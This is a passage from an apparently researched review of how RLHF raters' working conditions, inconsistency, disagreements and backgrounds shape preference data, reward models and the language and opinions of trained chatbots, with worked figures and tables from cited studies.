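Workers also describe conditions other than time pressure. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) ask whether lasting stress or distress changes what raters prefer. They call the idea plausible and the direct evidence limited. Most of what is publicly known about strain comes from safety labeling and content moderation, and no public source shows how often the same people also compare chatbot answers. Strain could affect preference data if a vendor moves workers from those jobs to comparing answers, or if the comparisons themselves involve prompts about suicide or abuse.

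They use a simple model to show why a large workforce might not dilute the effect. Let p be the share of raters who would normally choose answer A, f the fraction of ratings made under strain, and d the amount by which strain raises the probability of choosing A. The share the reward model learns from is then

p + f × d

If answers A and B are equally good, raters would choose A 50% of the time. If a fifth of the ratings come from strained raters, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose A, then A's share of the choices rises to 53%. Collecting ten times as many ratings under the same conditions leaves it at 53%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap between the answers grows from zero to ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

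Reinforcement learning can enlarge this small gap. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier version. With λ at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3, so a model that used to give the two answers equally often would give A about 77% of the time. These values are illustrative, and real training rarely reaches the ideal case. Nobody has measured f or d for chatbot raters, and if d is close to zero, the effect disappears.

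Raters who share a vendor and a schedule may also make similar mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, their ratings are as informative as those of about 48 independent people. This correlation makes the shift harder to estimate, though not larger. The usual check on a reward model would miss the shift, because engineers test whether the model predicts choices held back from training, and those choices come from the same raters.

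According to the hypothesis, raters under strain come to prefer replies that comfort the user immediately, agree without conditions, mirror the user's feelings and are slow to move on to advice. The researchers base this partly on attachment theory, which holds that distressed people seek closeness and safety. But an exhausted rater might just as well become impatient with emotional replies, or choose whichever reply is shorter.

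Their proposed audit tests finished models for this pattern with 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts, and situations on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. A model answers each prompt at least five times, and software measures features such as how early the first comforting sentence appears and the number of comforting sentences per piece of advice. If the answers are equally warm on every topic, the model probably had general training in friendliness. If the warmth is concentrated in answers about grief and loneliness, that is evidence for the hypothesis.

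It would be weak support, though, because a company might want a chatbot to be warmer to a grieving user than to someone asking about train times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that the audit can't establish the cause. Their planned pilot only tests the measurements, on three successive versions of a small Tülu 3 model. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model, so even a clear result would not be evidence about human raters' working conditions. The audit would also miss the damage that GlobalLogic's raters mostly worried about, such as factual errors nobody had time to catch.

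A better test needs data that vendors and clients keep private. One of the researchers' predictions is that a rater's preference for unconditional comfort grows with the amount of disturbing material she has seen. Her past ratings and their timestamps would be enough to check this, as long as the mix of prompts and the guidelines had not changed. Similar records could show whether choices drift during a long session, or whether many raters change at once after a new policy. When GlobalLogic's raters went from 30 minutes to 15, the company and Google could compare the same people's ratings before and after, but neither has published such a comparison.

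## Whether ratings record real preferences and what averaging does to them

The three views differ on whose judgment a rating reflects, but some ratings may not reflect anyone's judgment. One person rated the same exchange on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the exchange, a user wrote "Hello" and a chatbot answered "Hi there! How can I help you today?"

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that developers have spent years improving how they combine ratings but have hardly asked whether the ratings are preferences at all. They accept that raters probably have real preferences when one answer is clearly better. They worry more about questions of harm, politics or emotional support, where a rater may be forming a view for the first time.

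### Answers given without an opinion

Survey researchers have known since 1964 that many people answer questions on which they have no opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. That year, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave unrelated answers. Psychologists later found that people also form preferences on the spot. For example, they choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

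Ghafouri and colleagues place ratings on a spectrum by how much they reveal about the rater's values. Non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion, reveal nothing. Constructed preferences reveal a little, because the rater weighs real considerations, but only those that the wording and context bring to mind. Settled preferences reveal the most, because they stay the same over time and across wordings and fit the rater's other opinions. The researchers separately treat measurement artifacts, which occur when the task itself fails, for instance because the rater misunderstood the scale or didn't read the answer.

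To check whether ratings reflect real preferences, a developer can show raters the same item again later, reword it, swap the order of two answers or compare ratings of related items. A rater who always picks the answer on the left shows no preference about the content. But these tests can't detect when raters understand the question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every test. Interviews or statistical comparisons between groups of raters might reveal the difference.

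### The same answer, rated twice

The greeting comes from PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot answers. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in which one person gave nearly identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They found 136 in 683 pairs, or 20%, but in a check of almost 44,000 pairs, the rate was 55%. These rates are too far apart for either to be a safe estimate of how often raters contradict themselves.

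In 44 of these cases, the prompt, answer and model were identical. The researchers read them and judged 25 to be non-attitudes. They called 14 constructed preferences. One of these was a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which received scores of 87 and 54. A reader could see that answer as balanced or evasive. Four cases were artifacts. In one, the chatbot had only repeated the user's words, and the rater gave it 1 once and 47 another time. The last case looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

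All 25 non-attitudes concerned small talk or simple facts. That is partly a result of the method, because the researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, and few people have views about greetings. A greeting's score could also have changed for a sensible reason, such as the rater seeing it next to better or worse ones. The researchers picked these cases because they were inconsistent, so the cases can't show how common each type is.

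The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Nobody saw a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each rater's scores on seven pairs of similar prompts. In 240 of 673 cases, or 36%, the two scores were at least 15 points apart. That figure overstates the inconsistency, because the researchers themselves thought one prompt was worse than the other in four of the seven pairs. Their appendix implies that in 106 of the 240 cases, the rater scored the prompt they considered worse higher.

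A stricter count leaves 78 cases, about 12%. In 47 of them, a rater gave scores more than 30 points apart to two versions of what the researchers considered the same request. In the other 31, a rater scored the milder prompt clearly higher. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor might take the second request for ordinary engineering, and raters on average scored it 15 points lower than the first. This rater may have had a stable opinion about nuclear accidents but not recognized that the second request risked one.

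Neither analysis used choices between two answers, the data most reward models learn from. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that such choices can be easier to make than abstract judgments. Their evidence is therefore stronger for harm ratings than for preference data.

### Removing noise or removing people

The paper reports that removing highly inconsistent raters from the PluriHarms data reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points, but its appendix describes smaller effects. The researchers split the raters at the median, so the "highly inconsistent" raters were half of them. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves' average scores, so removing one half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

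For the verdicts, Li and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and checked whether most of them had scored a prompt above 50. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together that makes 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure probably combines them. They had also deliberately chosen mostly borderline prompts, where a small shift is enough to change the result.

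A change of this size would matter even if the raters who caused it had answered at random, but they probably didn't. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much a person's scores varied within one topic, such as harm to children, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A low result means the person scores prompts on the same topic similarly.

Suppose five prompts concern children's safety, ranging from a parent's question about warning signs to a request for help with grooming. One rater scores all five at 90 for harm. Another scores them 5, 30, 50, 80 and 100. The second rater has distinguished between the cases, but the measure would probably count her as less consistent. Her average is also lower, 53 against 90. The researchers likewise found that less consistent raters judged the prompts less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65, and concluded that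 inconsistency biases harm ratings toward permissiveness. But the measure may have produced some of that pattern by counting case-by-case judgment as inconsistency.

Filtering out inconsistent raters probably wouldn't exclude any demographic group, since age, education, race and politics hardly predicted a rater's inconsistency. But the raters it removed would be more lenient than those it kept, so it would filter by opinion. It would also address a smaller source of inconsistency than the topic. In the researchers' statistical model, the topic accounted for about half of the variation in inconsistency and the rater for only about a ninth. The researchers say nobody yet knows whether filtering would improve a reward model.

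Repeating items would be a fairer basis for removing raters than checking them against the majority, as the Venezuelan platforms did. It tests whether a rater gives the same answer to the same question, so the result doesn't depend on other people's opinions. Majority checks can't distinguish a careless person from a careful one who disagrees. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project with 10,000 ratings. A thorough version, with retests after a week or two, rewordings and interviews, would roughly double the cost.

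### How often raters agree

Published RLHF studies usually report how often two people agree with each other, which is cheaper to measure than whether one person makes the same choice when asked again. Two early OpenAI projects, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), compared choices made by their researchers as well as by hired labelers. *Safe RLHF* (2023) tested whether people agree more when they judge helpfulness and safety separately. Two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time on the best of four answers and 50% of the time on the better of two.

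| Study | What people judged | Who agreed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Best of four texts | Researchers with each other | 60% |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Best of four texts | Researchers with labelers | 38% (sentiment), 46% (summaries) |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Better of two summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% |
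| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Better of two summaries | Labelers with each other | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Ranked answers | Labelers with each other | 73% (training group), 77% (separate group) |
| Bai and colleagues | Better of two answers | Researchers with workers | 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Overall preference | Workers with each other | 62% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Helpfulness and safety, separately | Workers with each other | 69% and 67% |

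In OpenAI's 2020 project, the researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons but only 65% on the hardest. This is a problem for the view that raters apply the client's judgment, because on close pairs OpenAI had no single judgment to apply. One labeler matched a researcher's choice 72% of the time, and even the majority choice of three labelers matched it only 77% of the time.

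When the researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some had presumably missed something that a colleague pointed out, which suggests that part of the disagreement was error. But others may simply have given in, as some of GlobalLogic's raters did.

Agreement has not clearly improved since. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support people's control over their own decisions, 468 online workers scored 900 answers. Agreement between each worker's scores and the average of the others' was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers suspected that some workers lacked the necessary knowledge or spent too little time on the task.

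### Errors, unclear prompts and taste

An agreement rate of 73% could mean that everyone shares the same standards and sometimes makes mistakes, or that a minority consistently wants something else. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these possibilities by examining disagreements in two datasets. In MultiPref, four people judged each of 10,000 pairs of answers, and in HelpSteer2, three to five people judged each of 12,000 pairs. The researchers counted a pair as contested if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one felt strongly. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The original public version of HelpSteer2 had left out the items with the most disagreement.

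The researchers then read a sample of contested pairs and noted what might have divided the raters. One pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The table leaves out two causes that appeared in 5% of cases or fewer.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
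| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Declining for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |

Errors in answers divide raters less than one might expect, and when they do, the cause may be that only one rater noticed the mistake. When a prompt is unclear, raters who disagree could both be right about what some user meant. For example, when a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, one answer described the strengths of such a server and the other acted like one. Asking the user, rather than collecting more ratings, would solve this problem.

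Most of the other disagreements are about taste. For example, when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model answered in 356 words and the other in 53. A rater who prefers the short answer is expressing a real preference, but not a moral conviction. Disagreements closer to people's values, such as whether to decline a question about physically disciplining a pet, were common in MultiPref, which includes prompts written to provoke harmful answers. They were almost absent from HelpSteer2. How often raters disagree over values therefore depends heavily on what the prompts are about.

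Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. Their evidence shows how the two answers differed, but not why each person chose one. Three of the researchers independently coded 50 pairs from each dataset and reached only moderate agreement about the causes of disagreement. They also did not ask raters to judge the same pairs again, so they can't tell whether someone who chose the long answer about necklaces might have chosen the short one the next day. Ghafouri and colleagues would call a preference that changed like this constructed.

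The *Safe RLHF* figures point to another source of disagreement. Raters agreed more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall preference, so some of them probably saw the same strengths and weaknesses but weighted them differently. If a developer asks only for an overall preference, nobody can later separate those judgments from the weights. Asking about helpfulness and safety separately keeps that information and lets the developer choose the weights openly.

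Li and colleagues found some lasting differences in how people rated harm. Raters who had seen more toxic content online tended to give higher scores, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. Such traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the researchers allowed for interactions between them, whereas features of the prompts explained 27%. The traits' share was small partly because the prompts ranged from harmless to appalling, and even people with different values mostly agree about the extremes. Both groups of researchers can find support in these data, since part of the disagreement follows from who the raters are and a good deal remains unexplained.

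### From 70% to 99.98%

When three of ten raters disagree with the rest, standard training can remove their answer almost completely, and it does not distinguish careless clicks from real differences in preference. Ignoring the three improves the chatbot if they clicked carelessly, but if they wanted something different, the chatbot will serve people like them worse.

Take the earlier 7 to 3 split, with its score gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85, and let β be the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point (it was λ in the example about strained raters). The best possible solution multiplies the starting probability of every answer by e^(score/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When one divides A's probability by B's, the rescaling cancels out and only the gap between their scores remains:

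odds of A over B after training = odds before training × e^(gap/β)

With this gap, the multiplier is 7/3 raised to the power of 1/β. If β is 1, the multiplier is 7/3, and a model that began with equal odds gives A 70% of the time, just as the raters would. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is (7/3)^10, or about 4,784, and the model gives A 99.98% of the time. With the same β, even a six-to-four split would become 98.3%. The next table shows A's share of the model's A and B answers for different starting points.

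| Strength of the penalty (β) | A began at 10% | A began at 50% | A began at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 70% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 99.98% | 99.998% |

A strong penalty keeps the model close to its starting behavior, so it doesn't protect the minority either. If the starting model gave A only 10% of the time, training with β at 1 raises this to 21%, although 70% of the raters preferred A. The trained model matches the raters' split only when β is 1 and the starting odds are equal.

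Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a model rarely starts out equally likely to give either of two answers. In their experiments with two small models, the odds between two answers to the same prompt were often extremely uneven before reinforcement learning began. They suspect that length is one reason, because a model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, which usually makes a long answer far less likely than a short one. They call it "preference collapse" when the trained model practically never gives the answer the minority prefers.

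The calculation also assumes that the reward model learns the 7 to 3 split exactly and that its scores are on the scale the Bradley-Terry formula implies. It assumes that training reaches the best possible solution, although developers often stop early, and that the user receives answers drawn according to the model's probabilities, without a setting that favors the most likely words. Xiao and colleagues note that a reward model may overfit its training data, in which case β partly serves to correct its scores and does less harm than the formula suggests. The 99.98% is therefore best read as the figure training pushes toward, and a real chatbot would usually stop short of it.

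The first of these assumptions is probably too generous to current methods. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on their two datasets and found that the models scored one answer above the other by almost as much when raters were split as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2's five-point scale, one model trained on combined ratings scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed, and 1.34 points apart when some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Training on every individual vote did not solve the problem.

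It is less obvious that a chatbot should copy the raters' split. Suppose 70% of users prefer answer A, 30% prefer B, and the chatbot can't tell which users are which. If it always gives A, 70% of users get the answer they prefer. If it gives A only 70% of the time and B otherwise, 58% do (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). For a single question about necklaces, always giving the majority's answer is the better policy.

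Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to justify when people who lose on one issue have a chance of winning on others. But if most raters like long answers, someone who prefers short ones will be in the minority on thousands of unrelated prompts. A chatbot also misleads users who ask what people think about a divisive subject if it presents a view held by 70% of people as if everyone held it.

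### Methods that keep the disagreement

Xiao and colleagues changed the penalty so that it rewards the model for varied answers. In theory, this makes the model's choices match the reward model's split exactly, but the method also encouraged nonsense, because almost every string of words is meaningless and the reward model had never learned to score such strings. On perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, the smaller model scored 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. One output from the larger model was little more than the word "thank" repeated.

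They then applied the new penalty only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model. This brought the two models' choices 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's than standard RLHF did. But the comparison was with the reward model, not people, so any disagreement the reward model had not learned was still missing.

Zhang and colleagues instead built reward models that predict both an answer's average score and how widely people's scores would spread around it. A poem that everyone finds mediocre and one that half the raters love and half hate could have the same average but very different spreads. They tested whether reward models could distinguish pairs of answers on which raters disagreed from pairs on which they agreed. Guessing would be right half the time. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than that, while the new ones were right 58% to 65% of the time. Most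 of the new models also predicted raters' choices about as well as ordinary ones did.

The method is useful but far from reliable, and the developer must still decide what to do with a contested pair. Leaving it out of training would at least avoid teaching the model a firm preference that raters do not share. If the prompt is unclear, the developer could train the chatbot to ask what the user means. The method also needs several ratings per pair for at least part of the data, which adds cost. Even ten ratings are weak evidence about a single pair, because if people were evenly divided, at least seven out of ten raters would still choose A about 17% of the time by chance.

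In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, a developer trains a model to predict how each rater in the dataset would label a new item. The developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men, or a panel on which half the members have experienced online harassment. The system predicts each juror's label and combines these predictions into a verdict. This can give a minority more influence than its share of the workforce would, and anyone can see how the jurors split.

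The developer needs many ratings from each person to do this, as well as personal details that workers may not want to give. The jurors' votes are also only predictions. In the PluriHarms data, background traits explained so little of the variation that a jury balanced by age and sex could easily miss the actual disagreement. Li and colleagues predicted people's harm ratings better when they adapted safety models to individual raters, but the predictions still had much room for improvement.

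Ghafouri and colleagues' more basic objection to predicting individuals is that a rater may have no stable preference. A jury model trained on the person who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 would still give her a vote. A developer could find such cases before building the jury by repeating some items. In the PRISM data, though, the typical rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar exchanges, so a strict consistency test might leave very few jurors.

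## Whether raters' language and opinions can be found in trained models

If raters' judgment carries through training, a finished chatbot should write or argue a little like the people who rated it. Some developers publish versions of a model from before and after training on the feedback, so outsiders can see what changed. Comparing those changes with how the raters themselves write and argue is harder, because outsiders rarely know who the raters were.

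### "Delve" and African English

In April 2024 Alex Hern of the Guardian suggested that ChatGPT might overuse the word "delve" because of the people who rate its answers. AI companies hire cheap labor in Africa, and the word might be more common in the raters' English, such as Nigerian English. If so, users around the world were reading text influenced by those workers' dialect.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, first confirmed the overuse. In a database of 26.7 million mostly biomedical abstracts, "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. When they had ChatGPT-3.5 write roughly 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones, it used "delves" 183 times per million words. They found 21 words with this pattern, including "intricate", "underscores" and "boasts".

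They then looked for these words in the International Corpus of English, a set of text collections from many countries, and found no sign that they are more common in any one variety of English. This is weaker evidence against Hern than it seems, because most of the national collections have only about a million words. In a much larger collection, mostly of news, "delve" occurs about twice per million words. If Nigerians used it twice as often as other people, their collection would contain about four instances instead of two. Even if they used it no more than others, it would contain four or more by chance about one time in six.

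The corpus therefore can't rule out a modest difference between dialects. But ChatGPT-3.5 used "delves" more than 200 times as often as the news texts did, so training would have had to exaggerate the raters' habit enormously. This is possible, because reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference into a choice the model makes almost every time, but nobody has shown that it happened with "delve".

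Hern's explanation also requires that Africans rated the model. But InstructGPT's raters were mostly outside Africa, and Sama's labels were for a filter and would hardly have affected ChatGPT's choice of verbs. It isn't publicly known which chatbots the Kenyans on Remotasks helped train. Juzek and Ward point out that the developers keep their raters' identities secret.

The overused words also differ between models. Given the same summaries, GPT-4o-mini used "delves" only 23 times per million words, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. OpenAI may have intervened, raters may have started marking down words that had become notorious, or the difference may come from the method. The raters' dialect alone would not explain the change unless the raters had changed too.

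### Do raters like these words?

To find out when in training the words become common, Juzek and Ward used Llama 2, because Meta had released both a base version and a chat version. They measured how well each version predicted the next word of an abstract. The base version predicted human abstracts slightly better than ChatGPT's (1.62 against 1.63, where lower is better). The chat version predicted ChatGPT's better (0.89 against 1.05). Something in the later training had therefore made ChatGPT's style easier to predict, but that training included demonstrations as well as ratings, and the style includes much more than the 21 words.

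In a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) measured word use directly. They gave the first halves of 9,853 scientific abstracts to two versions of Llama 3.2, Base and Instruct, and had each write the rest. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in Base's text and 51.4 times in Instruct's. For "underscore", the rates were 4.3 and 124.9. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and all but one of them more often than the scientists had in the real second halves.

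This is good evidence that internet text alone doesn't explain the overuse, since the base model had learned from such text and used the words far less. It doesn't separate the effect of ratings from that of demonstrations. Juzek and Ward consider ratings the more likely cause because demonstrations are not known to have this effect.

They next tested whether raters would prefer text with more of the words that Llama Instruct overuses. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, and 90% of the participants were from Africa. Each participant compared up to 20 pairs of short abstracts. Llama Instruct had written both abstracts in each pair on the same subject, but one contained many more of the overused words. Participants chose that one 52.4% of the time.

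A preference this small could matter after amplification, but it may not exist. Juzek and Ward report it as highly significant, but their test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although only 213 people made them. Their second analysis, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, gives the same 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. However, they tested this figure against zero instead of the relevant baseline of 50%. It is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, and chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in eight.

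The experiment did not test "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every abstract that contained one of the 21 notorious words, which people had started to react against. In their earlier study, 201 participants in India had shown no clear preference overall, but when one abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, they chose the other about 58% of the time. People who now recognize the word as a sign of AI writing might have liked it in 2022.

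More importantly, neither experiment included raters from Britain or the United States, so even a strong preference among African participants would not have shown that they like these words more than other people do. To test Hern's idea properly, researchers would need to give the same pairs to raters in Lagos, Manila and Chicago. They would also need a record of who had rated ChatGPT.

Juzek and Ward offer another explanation, which fits the view that working conditions shape the ratings. Wherever they come from, raters who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. The experiment is poorly suited to testing this, because it paid about $15 an hour and excluded 187 of the 400 participants, most of them for failing attention checks. The excluded participants may have been more like hurried raters than the remaining participants were.

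Internet text may contribute more to other habits of style. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines chatbots' habit of denying one description of a thing to assert a more striking one. It traces the habit partly to advertising copy and motivational posts, but probably mainly to raters' choices. However, it compares human writing only with finished chatbots, not with a base model, and acknowledges that this can't settle the cause.

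### Opinions before and after human feedback

Opinions are easier to compare than vocabulary because pollsters have already recorded what large numbers of people think. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability each model gave to every answer and compared it with how Americans had answered, overall and in 60 groups.

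For a question with N answers in order, from "a great deal" to "not at all", they calculated

score = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

The distance is the average number of steps the model's answers would have to move to match the group's distribution. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always gives the next answer, "a fair amount", scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0. The table gives average scores for four of the models.

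| Model | Trained on human feedback | Very conservative | Moderate | Very liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21's j1-grande | No | 0.805 | 0.810 | 0.780 |
| AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta | Yes | 0.778 | 0.804 | 0.782 |
| OpenAI's davinci | No | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.768 |
| OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | Yes | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.711 |

The two models without feedback were slightly closer in opinion to very conservative Americans than to very liberal ones, while the two with feedback were closer to very liberal Americans. The models with feedback also leaned toward the opinions of educated and wealthy people. But text-davinci-003 was further than davinci from every ideological group, including liberals, so it's misleading to say that feedback made it agree with liberals.

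The scores fell partly because text-davinci-003 often gave nearly all its probability to one answer. For example, its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, a rate found in no large group of Americans. If a group splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, a model that always gives the majority's answer scores 0.6, while one that answers at random scores 0.9. Training may have lowered the scores by removing minority answers as well as by changing the opinions expressed.

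Raters could have caused the shift toward liberal and educated opinion. Anthropic's regular workers in 2022 were mostly young and college-educated, but the study included no Anthropic models. OpenAI had screened its InstructGPT labelers partly by how well they agreed with its researchers about sensitive texts, so the shift could also have come from the researchers. Guidelines and demonstrations are other possible sources. The models also differed in other ways, and j1-grande may have had some training on instructions, so the comparison is not a clean before-and-after test.

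The shift was also uneven. The generally liberal text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 gave conservative answers about religion. Raters from more religious countries might produce this mixture, but so might internet text, and without a record of the raters it's hard to do more than guess. All of these models are long out of date.

### Raters' backgrounds and their ratings

A group of raters can affect a model in its own way only if it rates differently from other groups. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides the kind of record that commercial developers keep private. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, answered questions about their backgrounds, values and wishes for AI, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the answers. The dataset links every score to the rater's profile.

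PRISM participants received no guidelines on what a good answer was, so the ratings reflect their own judgment more directly than most preference data do. The dataset includes samples of 300 people each from Britain and the United States, roughly matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity. Elsewhere, the researchers set quotas so that no region would dominate. Even so, the participants are disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all speak English.

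Before the conversations, participants scored how important various chatbot qualities were. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little disagreement. Reflecting the participant's values averaged 54, with scores spread across the whole scale. These priorities were only weakly related to the reasons people later gave for choosing a particular answer.

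Comparing countries is difficult because participants chose their own subjects, and Kirk and colleagues found that background somewhat influenced their choices. If Kenyans asked more about religion and Germans more about climate policy, their average scores could differ even if they would have rated the same answers alike. In the PluriHarms study, where everyone saw the same prompts, background traits explained very little.

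In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found some differences between groups of raters in another dataset, Community Alignment. Its raters compared four answers that a model had written to express different values. Raters' country affected how much they favored answers that recommended traditional, cautious choices and respect for authority. Their politics affected how they judged cultural or spiritual reflections. Age, sex and education were each related to how much raters preferred prose to lists.

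The researchers identified these differences with a statistical test that shows whether an effect exists, but their list doesn't give the size or direction of the effects. They had also removed non-English conversations. Format divided individual raters far more than any other feature. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A chatbot's use of bullet points might therefore be the clearest trace of its raters' personal preferences.

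### What preference datasets reward

Movva and colleagues also examined what raters collectively chose in seven datasets. They represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and calculated the difference between the two lists in each pair. A small neural network then identified 32 recurring kinds of difference per dataset, about four of which applied to each pair. A language model described each kind in words, and the researchers estimated how much it changed an answer's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

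The table shows some of these effects in percentage points. HH-RLHF is the public version of the comparisons that Anthropic's workers made in 2022, and LMArena is the current name of Chatbot Arena.

| Dataset | More likely to win | Less likely to win |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Advice without clarifying questions (+7) | Expressing uncertainty or deflecting (−14), helping with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
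| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give opinions on controversial topics (−14), asserting definite opinions (−8) |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusing a request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps over advice about mindset (+17) | Emphasizing environmental sustainability (−34) |

Different groups rewarded different behavior. Jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. The raters' tastes can't explain all of these differences, because the datasets also had different prompts, instructions and answers. For example, LMArena visitors write their own prompts, and a person who has asked for an erotic story will naturally vote against a refusal.

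The result for sustainability shows the risk of inferring raters' opinions directly from their ratings. Raters in Community Alignment marked down answers that brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant, such as advice to a beginner to choose a web host powered by renewable energy. Those ratings could be mistaken for a lack of concern about the environment, but 75% of the raters described themselves as politically center or left. A reward model could still learn a general dislike of environmental advice, which few of the raters held.

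Movva and colleagues showed that a group's preference can reach a reward model. They trained one on LMArena's choices and tested whether it could pick out safe answers. It was right 8.9% of the time, while guessing would have scored 25%. They then reversed the choices in the 1,000 pairs that most clearly set a refusal against an unsafe answer, and the score rose to 46.2%. The original choices had therefore made the reward model score unsafe answers higher. The researchers did not go on to train a chatbot with the reward model, so the experiment does not show whether the preference would carry over to a chatbot.

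The 32 features captured on average about two thirds of the reward models' improvement over guessing. For HH-RLHF they captured only 30%, so much of what a reward model learns from Anthropic's 2022 workers is still unexplained.

### When a model takes a position

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed newer models through training to see when their positions changed. They trained base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, first on demonstrations and then on preference data. At regular intervals they asked the models 550 questions, adapted from PRISM, on 11 topics such as abortion and immigration. GPT-4o classified every answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its classifications and agreed with 92%.

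When the researchers trained a small Llama model on demonstrations from a dataset called WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on another dataset, Alpaca, instead barely raised that probability, but it raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. These changes matched the data, since 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

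Preference training usually changed much less. For instance, training a Llama model on the choices of Anthropic's 2022 workers barely changed its answers about abortion. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training rarely realigns a model's values, but some of the changes they measured are fairly large. With a dataset called UltraFeedback, supportive answers about climate change rose by 20 points under a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and by 27 under another method. UltraFeedback's ratings came from an AI model, so these increases are not evidence of human raters' opinions either.

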